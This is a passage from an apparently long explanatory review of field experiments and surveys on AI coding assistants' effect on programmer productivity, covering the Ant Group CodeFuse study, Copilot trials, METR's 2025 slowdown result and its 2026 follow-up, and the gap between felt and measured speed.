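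Ant Group didn't randomly choose who got the tool, although the paper's subtitle calls the study a field experiment and the text mentions a random sample of 1,219 programmers. The 335 programmers in the treated group all belonged to two departments, and the 884 in the comparison group worked in others. Gambacorta uses a better term, "quasi-experiment", in later slides.

To make the groups comparable, Gambacorta and colleagues matched each CodeFuse programmer with people elsewhere who had similar past output, job level and experience. They then compared how much each group's output changed. This removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time, but not one that arose that autumn, such as a product launch in one of the two departments. Matching on individual traits doesn't help either, because a launch would make everyone in the department busier at once.

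More than a third of the gap comes from a fall in the comparison group's output. (The paper's text attributes the fall to the CodeFuse group, but its table shows it in the comparison group.) Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the fall to a week-long public holiday in October. Since the holiday applied to both groups, the result depends on whether the two departments using CodeFuse would have slowed down as much as the others if they hadn't had it.

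The 55% is also hard to interpret because it is a difference of 0.55 in the logarithm of lines of code. Such a difference can be read as a percentage when it is small, but 0.55 corresponds to a rise of about 73%. Logarithms also give a lot of weight to people who start from zero. The data include a value for every programmer in every two-week period, with a minimum of zero, so the researchers presumably added one line to each count to handle the zeros. On that scale, the average would rise by 0.55 if 12% of the programmers went from no lines to 100 and nobody else changed. Values in the CodeFuse group did become less spread out after the launch, as one would expect if fewer people had periods without code. The tool may therefore have led more people to write some code without making the typical programmer 55% more productive.

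Lines written by CodeFuse account for 11 to 18 points of the gain. Gambacorta and colleagues think the rest came from programmers using the time they saved to write other code. That is possible, but a busier department would produce the same pattern.

In the Ant Group study, the gain was 67% for programmers with up to a year's experience and not statistically significant for the others. The Microsoft result was in the same direction, but the two studies divide people very differently. Someone with 18 months' experience counts as senior in the Ant Group study, while someone 18 months into a job at Microsoft falls in the newer half. The most experienced programmers at Ant Group asked CodeFuse for help about half as often as the newest ones, but accepted a similar share of its suggestions. Their lower use may explain their smaller gain.

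### A three-week trial with no measurable gain

Microsoft researchers also ran a much smaller randomized trial of Copilot, reported in *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024). They invited 10,000 engineers at a large software company, and 228 eligible people joined. They randomly assigned those who had never really used Copilot either to start using it or to keep working without it. For three weeks, participants kept a short daily diary while the company's systems recorded their work as usual.

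The researchers compared each group's records with those from the six weeks before and found no statistically significant effect on output. The Copilot group's pull requests rose by 0.1 relative to the control group's, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 90% of the time. Code changes and time spent developing both fell slightly, by amounts that chance could easily explain. Participants still rated AI coding tools as more useful after trying Copilot than before.

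This result is compatible with those of the larger trials. The final analysis had only 35 people with Copilot and 29 without, and the reported figures imply a standard error of very roughly 0.8 pull requests. The gain in the larger Microsoft trial was about a quarter of a pull request a week, or 0.7 over three weeks, so Butler and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. They list their trial's power to detect a change in pull requests as 1.0, which would mean near certainty, but they also say that the group may have been too small, which is much more plausible.

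Some participants also didn't follow their assignments. About a quarter of the control group said they had tried generative AI during the three weeks, and about a quarter of the Copilot group never used it. Butler and colleagues left these people out, which partly undoes the random assignment, because people who follow instructions may differ from those who don't. The researchers had balanced the groups by gender, for example, but the final Copilot group had 10 women out of 35 and the final control group had 3 out of 29.

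They could instead have kept everyone in the analysis and scaled up the effect of access, as Cui and colleagues did. With 75% of one group and 25% of the other using AI, take-up differs by 50 percentage points, so the effect of use would be twice the effect of access. This would have preserved the random comparison, though the estimate would still have been very imprecise.

Butler and colleagues suggest that three weeks was too short for people to learn the tool. Many participants also did little coding in that time because they were planning, on call or on vacation. The Microsoft trial does not clearly support the idea that the gains take months to appear. Cui and colleagues estimate a 32% rise in pull requests both in the first three months of use and in later months, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a good deal of learning.

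### Can AI raise the count without raising the work done?

Becker and colleagues object to output counts because programmers with AI can split or pad the same work. Padding could inflate the Ant Group result, which is measured in lines of code, but splitting would not change the number of lines. The Copilot results are measured in pull requests, so splitting could inflate them, while padding would have no effect because a long pull request still counts as one.

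Cui and colleagues reply that each organization has its own norms about what belongs in a pull request, so the usual size should stay fairly stable. Random assignment also helps, because if Microsoft had told all its developers to submit smaller changes, both groups' counts would have risen without affecting the comparison. Microsoft also gave the treated developers no instructions about their workload, so they had no obvious reason to inflate their numbers.

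But Copilot could change the size of a pull request without anyone trying to inflate the count. A programmer who can now write tests in a few minutes might submit them separately, instead of including them with the next feature or not writing them at all. The norms argument makes a large change less likely, but it isn't a measurement. Cui and colleagues had data on how many files each pull request touched at Microsoft, and used them to adjust another measure, but they don't report whether that number changed.

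The other results give a weak check on whether developers were splitting the same work into more pull requests. If they were, each pull request should contain fewer commits. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 27% and commits by 18%, so there were about 7% fewer commits per pull request. Modest splitting could explain this drop, but so could Copilot users committing less often, and the standard errors are too large to show that there was any change at all.

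Inflation is a greater risk when the count becomes a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. It found that the added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, though developers there chose when to start using AI. The larger size is evidence against engineers having split the same work into more pull requests, but it doesn't rule out their having padded them with unnecessary code.

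A company trial could test for both by having reviewers judge how much each change accomplishes without knowing which group it came from. None of these studies did that.

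## Time taken on developers' own tasks

Another way to stop AI from changing the unit of output is to fix the work in advance. Programmers list jobs they already intend to do, before they know which ones they may use AI for. The researchers then randomly choose the jobs for which AI is allowed and compare how long the two sets take. Splitting a job into three pull requests doesn't make a programmer look more productive, because the time spent on all three counts toward the same job. The work is as realistic as in the company trials.

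In the main trial of this kind, which Becker and colleagues ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects through their own contacts, online forums and GitHub profiles. Of the 51 people who filled in a first survey, about 20 qualified and had the time, and 16 completed tasks for the trial. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The average project was about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the trial, Joel Becker (2025) said the projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the compiler for the Haskell language. The researchers paid the developers $150 an hour.

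Each developer first listed bugs to fix, features to add and similar work, and split anything likely to take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Otherwise, the developer couldn't use even line completion if it relied on a language model.

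Developers did the tasks in any order, usually recording their screens, and submitted each result to their project as a pull request. Another contributor typically reviewed it and asked for changes. The developer then reported how long the work had taken before and after review, and the researchers added the two figures. The 246 completed tasks took two hours on average.

Most participants used Cursor. The researchers paid for subscriptions and used a half-hour call to check that each participant could get Cursor's agent to edit a file, accept the changes and undo them. Developers used the agent on 55% of the tasks where they could use AI and the chat window on 48%. In a sample of screen recordings, the most common models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best available at the time.

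The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers could choose not to use it. The recordings suggest that most people followed the assignment. Developers prompted a model in about 84% of the sampled tasks that allowed AI, and used AI in 3 of the 54 that prohibited it. Adjusting for actual use, as with the Copilot trials, would raise the slowdown only to about 25%.

### How 34% became 19%

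Becker and colleagues define the effect they want to estimate as

S = E[time with AI allowed] ÷ E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

where E means the average over all tasks. A value of 0.19 means that tasks took 19% more time with AI allowed, and a negative value would mean that AI saved time.

Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI tasks took 34% longer on average, but they seem to have been slightly harder by chance. Before the coin flips, developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the others 106 minutes. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, the AI tasks would have taken 9% longer even if AI made no difference. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, a slowdown of 22%.

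The researchers made this correction with a regression:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI use and 0 otherwise, and d, which is estimated from the data, measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts. Adjusting for the forecasts is fair because developers made them before the coin flip. It also removes a lot of noise because the forecasts predicted actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. The estimate of b is 0.172, and e to the power 0.172 is about 1.19, which gives the published slowdown of 19%.

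Part of the drop from 34% to 19% comes from averaging logarithms instead of minutes, though Becker and colleagues attribute all of it to the difference in difficulty. Lijo separated the two causes by calculating both kinds of average from the public data, with and without the forecasts.

| What the calculation averages | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 34% longer | 24% longer |
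| Logarithm of minutes | 23% longer | 19% longer |

S compares average minutes, so 24% is the better estimate. The logarithmic figure of 19% would match it only if the unexplained variation in times were equal in the two conditions. Lijo found somewhat more variation with AI, enough to explain most of the gap between the two figures. The 24% also better describes the total hours a team would spend, though 19% is more representative of a typical task.

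The difference between these figures is small compared with the sampling error. The published 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, or speed ratios from 0.98 to 0.72.

### Where the time went

To find out what developers were doing, the researchers had people label 128 screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds. After they removed faulty recordings, cases of cheating and recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%, they were left with 74 tasks and 84 hours of video.

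When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it (4% of their time) and reviewing or cleaning up its output (9%). They were also idle more, and one developer described going on Twitter while the AI generated code.

Steve Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, an analysis written with early access to the study, notes that the shares of time can be misleading because tasks with AI took longer. Developers spent about as many minutes on testing and on managing their setup as they did without AI. They saved some time on writing and research, but prompting, waiting and reviewing added more time than that. Newman suggests the extra idle time may come from people losing concentration while they wait.

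The labeled tasks aren't representative, though. They lasted 68 minutes on average, compared with two hours for all tasks. According to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing, partly because shorter videos cost less to label. The labeled recordings are therefore a better guide to how AI changes a fairly routine hour of work than to what happened in the sessions where AI slowed developers most.

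### Twenty-one possible explanations

Having the option to use AI made the developers slower, which is odd because they could have ignored it whenever it wasn't helping. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys, the recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations reliably.

| Verdict | Explanations |
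|---|---|
| Some evidence for (5) | Overoptimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge about the code |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the study; unrepresentative tasks; AI leading people to do more on each task; order of tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; weaker first versions; below-average skill with AI; waiting for the model; not getting the best out of the models |
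| Evidence against (6) | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; choice of time measure; choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Overoptimism explains why developers kept using the AI, because they expected it to save time and afterwards still believed it had. It doesn't explain why the AI slowed them down, so at least one of the other explanations must also be right.

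The best evidence about the slowdown concerns developers' familiarity with the task. Halfway through the trial, the researchers began asking developers to rate how much experience they had with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. The slowdown was larger on familiar tasks and on tasks that needed little looking up. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) thought a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI. Becker describes the opposite case, in which an expert already knows the solution and only has to type it in, so explaining it to an AI is extra work.

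Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate. It fits the results at Microsoft, where Copilot seemed to help newer employees more. It also supports the suspicion that the HTTP-server result wouldn't apply to people who know their code. But the ratings cover only about half the tasks, and the developers decided for themselves what counted as familiar.

The evidence about project size is weaker, because every project in the trial was large. It consists mostly of developers' accounts, such as one of an AI that started editing unrelated parts of a long file. Earlier trials with small programs found time savings, but they differed from this one in so many other ways that comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of size.

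Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. Rejected changes still took time, because developers had to write the prompt, wait, and read or test the code before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour this way before undoing everything and starting again by hand. Accepted code also took time to check and fix. Three quarters of the developers read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. Becker suggests that an AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before people could accept its code with little checking. If this guess is right, it would explain how a model can solve many problems and still save no time.

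The last of the five is knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions of the software, and found it very hard to convey that kind of knowledge to the model. Another compared the AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place. Someone who has maintained a project for five years doesn't make such mistakes, so the study was comparing work with AI to the work of developers who were unusually fast without it.

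Old projects with long-standing maintainers tend to be large, familiar to their developers and dependent on unwritten knowledge, so this trial can't separate the effects of these three factors. All three would matter less to someone starting a small program or joining a project for the first time.

Two of the unclear explanations would change how to interpret the 19% slowdown. One is that AI may have led developers to do more on each task. They added 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, although a gap that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time if AI had no effect. The researchers told Newman that they had noticed slightly more tests and comments in the code written with AI allowed. If so, part of the extra time produced something useful. But developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what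 you'd expect if the extra work were causing the slowdown.

Developers may also have traded speed for ease. Some found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Choosing slower but easier work can be reasonable, even though it appears as a loss when only time is measured.

Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that developers overused AI. Newman reports that 70 of the tasks came from developers who described their AI use as normal, 119 from those who were experimenting and 57 from those who used AI as much as possible. The first group was slowed down less than the others but still wasn't faster with AI. Overuse might therefore account for some of the slowdown, but it can't be hiding a large benefit unless the developers in the first group were wrong to call their use normal.

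### Sixteen developers

With only 16 developers, one or two unusual people could shift the average. The individual estimates suggest a slowdown for 12 of the 16. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time.

The width of the confidence interval also depends on the method used to account for several tasks coming from the same developer. Lijo used a method that leaves out one developer at a time and is designed for small numbers of participants, and got an interval from 0.2% less time to 42% more, which just includes zero. Becker and colleagues tried several methods and got mostly similar intervals, with a somewhat wider one when they repeatedly resampled both developers and tasks.

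In a trial this size, an estimated slowdown has to be about 17% or more to be statistically significant. Lijo calculates that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 25%, and that it would have needed about 1,350 tasks to have the same chance of detecting a 10% slowdown. The estimated 19% slowdown may therefore be exaggerated, for the same reason as the 26% gain in the Copilot trials.

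The trial gives much stronger evidence against a large time saving. Even at 99% confidence instead of 95%, Lijo's interval extends only to a saving of about 7%. Anyone who thinks AI was saving these developers a fifth of their time has to argue that the trial was biased, because chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

None of these intervals accounts for how the 16 developers were chosen. They volunteered, and people who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to give it up for half their tasks. A trial with other developers or projects could give a quite different result, even if it were large enough to remove nearly all the sampling error.

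### Too little practice with Cursor?

Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison suspected that the trial had mainly measured how much developers slow down while they get used to a new way of working.

In a reply that Willison published alongside the objection, Nate Rush, one of the researchers, pointed out that participants in some trials with positive results had no more experience with their tools than these developers had. More than 90% of the developers had already used language models, and before the results came in, outside reviewers had regarded prompting as the skill that mattered. Rush added that recruiting only heavy users would make AI look better than it is if those users had become worse at programming without it.

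The data show little evidence of a short learning curve. Developers with and without earlier Cursor experience had similar slowdowns, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no clear difference. However, the one developer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI, which Willison cited as a sign that practice helps.

After publication, however, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and adding their tasks to the group with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience changes that group's estimate from a 25% speedup to about zero, as Becker and colleagues report in a footnote.

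Two people are too few to show whether practice helps. The learning curve might be hundreds of hours long for some skills, and both Rush and Becker leave the question open.

### Self-reported time and the choice of order

Developers reported their own times and could have misjudged them, so the researchers checked the tasks that had screen recordings. The slowdown on those tasks was 25% measured by the length of the recordings and 24% measured by the reported times. Misreporting therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. A harder problem is that developers sometimes worked on more than one task at a time and had to judge how to divide the minutes between them.

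About 12% of the tasks hadn't gone through review by the end of the trial, so the researchers filled in the missing review time with the average for the same condition. To test the effect of this, they added an hour to each unreviewed task in one condition and nothing in the other. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour. Both tests were severe, since review time actually averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without.

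Participants were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry, with or without AI. Becker found no persuasive evidence in the recordings that they were deliberately working slowly. Hourly pay could still have had a larger effect with AI if it made people content to wait for a model to respond. Some participants might also have tried especially hard without AI to outperform it. Newman points out that this enthusiasm should fade over the weeks, but the slowdown showed no sign of shrinking.

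The statistician Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that developers could choose the order of their tasks knowing which ones allowed AI. Work on one task can also affect the next, because people learn or get tired, but the analysis assumes that each task's time depends only on whether that task allowed AI.

This weakness biases the result only under certain conditions. Tiredness would affect both sets of tasks alike, but it would make AI look worse if developers tended to do the tasks without AI when they were fresh. AI would also look worse if developers learned something about the code from using AI that then sped up their later work without AI. Becker and colleagues had no reports of developers ordering their tasks this way, but they didn't see everyone's whole working day, and they list the explanation as unclear. A future trial could avoid the first problem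 by having developers choose their next task before a coin flip decides whether they can use AI.

Abandoned tasks could cause a similar bias. Developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. If developers gave up more readily when they couldn't use AI, the tasks they finished without it would be easier on average, and AI would look slower. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, which is consistent with this bias, although equal odds would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. The researchers reviewed the dropped tasks and questioned the developers, and found no sign that they dropped tasks because they couldn't use AI.

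Another 13 tasks were simply unfinished at the end, divided almost equally between the conditions. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.

### One effect for everyone

Recht also criticizes the regression for assuming that AI changes everybody's time by the same percentage, which is almost certainly false. For example, developers weren't slowed down at all on the tasks where they had forecast the biggest savings.

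Random assignment still allows a fair estimate of the average effect, and adding a separate term for each developer's usual speed changes that estimate little. But the regression can't show whether the average describes many of the developers or only a few.

Recht would have preferred to see only the average times and their spread in each condition, and called on METR to publish the data, which it did. The plain averages give the 34% slowdown, so the simpler analysis makes AI look worse, partly because the tasks in the two conditions happened to differ in difficulty.

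In *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a set of exercises built on the released data, Alex Reinhart (2025) suggests considering a hierarchical model, which gives each developer a separate effect but assumes that the effects come from a common distribution. A developer with only a few tasks then gets an estimate close to the group average, while one with many tasks keeps an estimate closer to their own results. This is a better way to study differences between developers, but with about 15 tasks per developer, the individual estimates would still be rough. Lijo looked for a difference in AI's effect between short and long tasks and found little evidence of one.

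### Early-2025 tools in one setting

Becker and colleagues list six conclusions that their results don't support, including that AI fails to speed up most developers, that nobody could use the existing tools better, and that future tools won't help the same developers on the same projects. They consider their data compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

The tools have also changed a great deal. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and Newman notes that none of them had adopted newer agents such as Claude Code. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but it couldn't measure how much more in its second experiment because many developers avoided working without AI.

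In an article about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) acknowledged that the statistical evidence was weaker for the slowdown than for developers' misjudgment of AI's effect on their speed. It considered leading with the misjudgment for that reason, and because the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or later models. It still put the slowdown in the headline, because playing down a measured result would have meant trusting its own beliefs about AI over the data.

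## Felt speed and measured speed

Asking programmers how much time a coding assistant saves them is much cheaper than running a trial, but the answers are useful only if programmers can judge this accurately. In the 2025 trial where experienced developers took 19% longer with AI allowed, the developers expected AI to make them faster and still believed afterward that it had.

### Forecasts and hindsight

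Before each coin flip, developers forecast how long the task would take, averaging about 85 minutes with AI and 112 without, a saving of 24%. At the end, a survey asked them how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. An answer of 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast, 1 meant no difference and 0.5 meant twice as slow, so they could easily have reported a slowdown. On average, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

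Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result. They told them about the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and offered at least $50 for a perfect prediction. Both groups' predictions were further off than the developers' own.

| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | 39% less | 1.64 |
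| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers, in advance | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The developers' estimate after the study differed from the measured result by 39 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, since even the most favorable end of the trial's 95% confidence interval is a 2% increase in time taken.

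The developers misjudged how much AI would change their task times, but they could tell long tasks from short ones about equally well in both conditions. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't.

The developers had some idea of where AI would help, since the slowdown was smaller on tasks where they forecast a larger saving. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a similar pattern in METR's follow-up trial. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is weak support, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly for the contrast it produced and didn't calculate margins of error. Still, programmers may be better at judging which tasks suit AI than how much time it saves them.

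### Why the saving is hard to judge

People may mistake less effort for less time. The most direct evidence comes from outside programming. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, studied 1,237 American adults and 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or summarizing an article. Some participants only predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them, alone or with a chatbot. Predictions for working alone were accurate to within a few seconds on average, but tasks done with the chatbot took almost a minute longer than predicted. The chatbot saved no time overall, but people who used it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale.

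Yu and colleagues suggest that the lower effort may explain the error. Their design can't show this, because the people who made the predictions hadn't done the tasks. They could only have relied on impressions from earlier use of AI, and how often people used AI didn't predict the size of their error.

Some programmers in the 2025 trial said AI made the work less tiring, but at least one noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues also had developers rate the effort of each task from 1 to 5. Comparing those ratings between the two conditions would test whether AI reduced effort better than the comments do.

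People can also misjudge how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read Java code with and without a chatbot. Every few seconds a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button. Slower responses mean the main task is taking more attention. Responses were 11.2% slower with AI, but the students rated their workload about the same. They were still 6.9% slower in a quiz afterwards, without the chatbot. Half of the students rarely or never used language models, so some of the extra load may have come from unfamiliarity. The effort explanation also depends on AI making work feel easier, which it didn't do in this study.

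Unnoticed waiting seems to explain much less. Developers in the 2025 trial spent 4% of their time waiting for AI output, or about five minutes of a job that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without it. A developer who forgot all of that waiting would remember 114 minutes, still far more than the 80 that the survey answers imply. Their extra idle time with AI could add to the error. But in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the model took only about three seconds to respond, and people still expected too much of it.

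Developers' own time reports also seem to have included the waiting, since they showed almost the same slowdown as the screen recordings. Developers may have read the times off the recordings, so the reports don't show how long the work felt. They do show that developers had roughly correct figures for the work they had done, but developers had no figure for how long the same task would have taken in the trial's other condition.

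This last explanation seems the most convincing. A developer who has spent two hours on a task with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Comparing it with other tasks helps little, because tasks differ so much. The average developer in the trial finished eight or nine tasks with AI allowed and seven without. The standard deviation of the forecast times was about 60% to 70% of their average, so even if AI had no effect, a developer's average times with and without it would typically differ by about a third. With that much variation, a 19% slowdown would be very hard to notice.

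In the HTTP-server trial, Peng and colleagues asked the programmers who had used Copilot for the task how much it had raised their productivity. They showed the control group a one-minute demonstration video and asked how much Copilot would have helped. The average answer was 35% in both groups.

In that trial, though, participants seem to have underestimated the benefit. Their estimate of 35% implies a speed ratio of 1.35 if read as a gain in productivity, or 1.54 if read as a reduction in time, but the measured ratio was 2.26. The underestimate could be due to chance, since both 1.35 and 1.54 lie within the trial's wide confidence interval.

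The two trials had opposite results, but participants in both believed the assistant had made them moderately faster. They may have been reporting a general expectation about AI more than anything they had noticed while working. The outside experts' forecasts fit this account, because the experts hadn't done the tasks and so couldn't have been misled by lower effort or by forgetting time spent waiting. But there were only two trials, and they used different tools and tasks, so the similar beliefs could be a coincidence.

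### What survey questions can record

The literature as a whole also looks more favorable when researchers rely on opinions. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers, 27 of which explicitly studied productivity, and classified 167 results from those 27 by direction. The table divides these results in two ways, first by what the researchers measured and then by how they reported it. The remaining few percent were mixed.

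| Kind of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |
| Tendency described by the researchers | 54 | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Shares of respondents | 37 | 57% | 30% | 0% |
| Statistically tested | 76 | 54% | 32% | 13% |

The gap between perceived and objective results is consistent with people overestimating the benefits of AI, but it could have other causes. The two sets of results come mostly from different studies, with different tools and tasks. Wittig and colleagues call their statistical comparisons exploratory because several results often come from the same paper.

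The figure for statistically tested results is lower partly because of how the review defines a positive result. A tested result must be statistically significant to count, so a real gain that a small study fails to confirm isn't counted as positive. An author's description of a tendency doesn't have to meet that standard. The percentages also count small and large improvements equally.

The wording of survey questions can hide harm. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking people whether they agree that the AI tool improves their productivity. Someone who disagrees may mean that it makes no difference or that it makes them less productive. Suppose six of ten programmers become 20% faster. Then 60% will agree whether the other four are unaffected or take twice as long, although in the second case the team is worse off. This may be one reason why none of the 37 results based on shares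 of respondents was negative.

A scale that runs from "much less time" to "much more time", with a neutral midpoint, avoids the problem. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) used such a scale to survey developers at two points in time. It found that 69% thought they were spending less time on six development tasks, though reviewing was the one task where the average answer didn't show a saving. But better wording doesn't guarantee accurate answers. The developers in the 2025 trial could have answered that AI had slowed them down, and on average they still reported a gain.

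Programmers can evidently like a coding assistant without claiming that it saves them much time, so asking about satisfaction does not replace asking about time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied while saving only about half an hour a week, and more than 100 saved over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied.

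### Three times the speed, up to twice the value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates on three questions about the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. One question was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

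A speedup can be larger than the gain in value because AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is 4 hours on the website and 36 on everything else. Without AI, the same work would have taken 120 + 36 = 156 hours, so the academic appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But if the website matters little, the week's work is hardly more valuable than before.

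METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because they take little effort with AI. They may be common. In an analysis of how its staff used Claude Code, METR (2026) looked at eight pull requests by one employee and found that the employee wouldn't have done about half of the estimated work without AI. Someone who estimates their speedup from AI by imagining doing all of this work by hand will give a high figure.

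METR considers value the more useful quantity but doesn't treat the answers as measurements. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but didn't. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

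METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have given more accurate answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, and METR weakly favors this explanation. But they may also have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

Looking back, respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the 2025 trial. That figure is close to what the trial's developers believed at the time. Those developers were slower with AI, but the survey respondents were different people estimating value rather than speed, so the two results don't contradict each other. METR concludes that a typical gain as large as the one reported isn't implausible, but that people might give lower answers if they thought about the question for longer. It regards surveys as "a flawed but useful complement" to trials and other evidence.

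### The case for asking anyway

Surveys can cover gains that trials leave out. In METR's follow-up trial, some developers kept out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those are probably the tasks where it helps most. A trial that times one task at a time also misses the benefit of running several agents at once. Among the seven employees in the METR analysis, the one with the largest estimated time saving averaged more than 2 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5.

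Subtracting 40 percentage points from every later survey would also be a mistake. That gap comes from one trial of 16 developers using early-2025 tools, and METR knows of no other study that compares survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. If newer tools save much more time, an estimate that was far too high then could be about right now, or even too low.

People's own estimates can also be lower than other estimates. METR had a language model estimate how long its employees' tasks would have taken without AI, and the resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Several employees estimated their own savings, and every figure was lower than the model's. The analysis treats the model's figures as a rough upper limit, so the employees' lower estimates aren't necessarily accurate.

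This is a good reason not to dismiss self-reports, but it doesn't show how large the gains are. No trial has tested the threefold speedup reported in METR's survey on the people surveyed. Agents may also make self-reports less accurate. Developers in the 2025 trial knew roughly how long they had worked on each task, but some in the follow-up told METR that this was hard to report because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

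## Developers who will not work without AI

To measure what AI adds, researchers need some people to work without it. In 2022 this was easy, because nearly everyone already did. By early 2026 many developers relied on coding agents, and some turned down paid studies because they would have had to give up AI for half their work.

Wide adoption of AI makes both of the usual trial designs less reliable. If researchers offer a tool to a random half of the developers, as in the company trials of Copilot, the other half may already be using something similar. Suppose 98% of the developers offered the tool use AI, and so do 95% of the others. To estimate the effect of using AI, researchers divide the effect of the offer by the difference in use. That difference is only 3 percentage points here, so the division makes any error in the effect of the offer about 33 times as large. Researchers can avoid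 this by forbidding AI instead, but then the people and tasks that AI helps most may never enter the trial.

### A second experiment

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it repeated its 2025 trial, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the new results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explain why they don't trust them.

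The experiment began in August 2025 and worked much like the original, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The data cover 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). Ten had taken part in the original trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Developers earned $50 an hour, down from $150 in the original trial.

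| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Second experiment, returning | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Second experiment, new | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

Neither of the new estimates is statistically significant. Weighting them by their precision gives a combined saving of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 17% less time to 5% more. The new developers saved less than the returning ones, although the 2025 trial suggested that AI would help more on small, young projects like theirs. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would still appear about a third of the time, so it may be due to chance.

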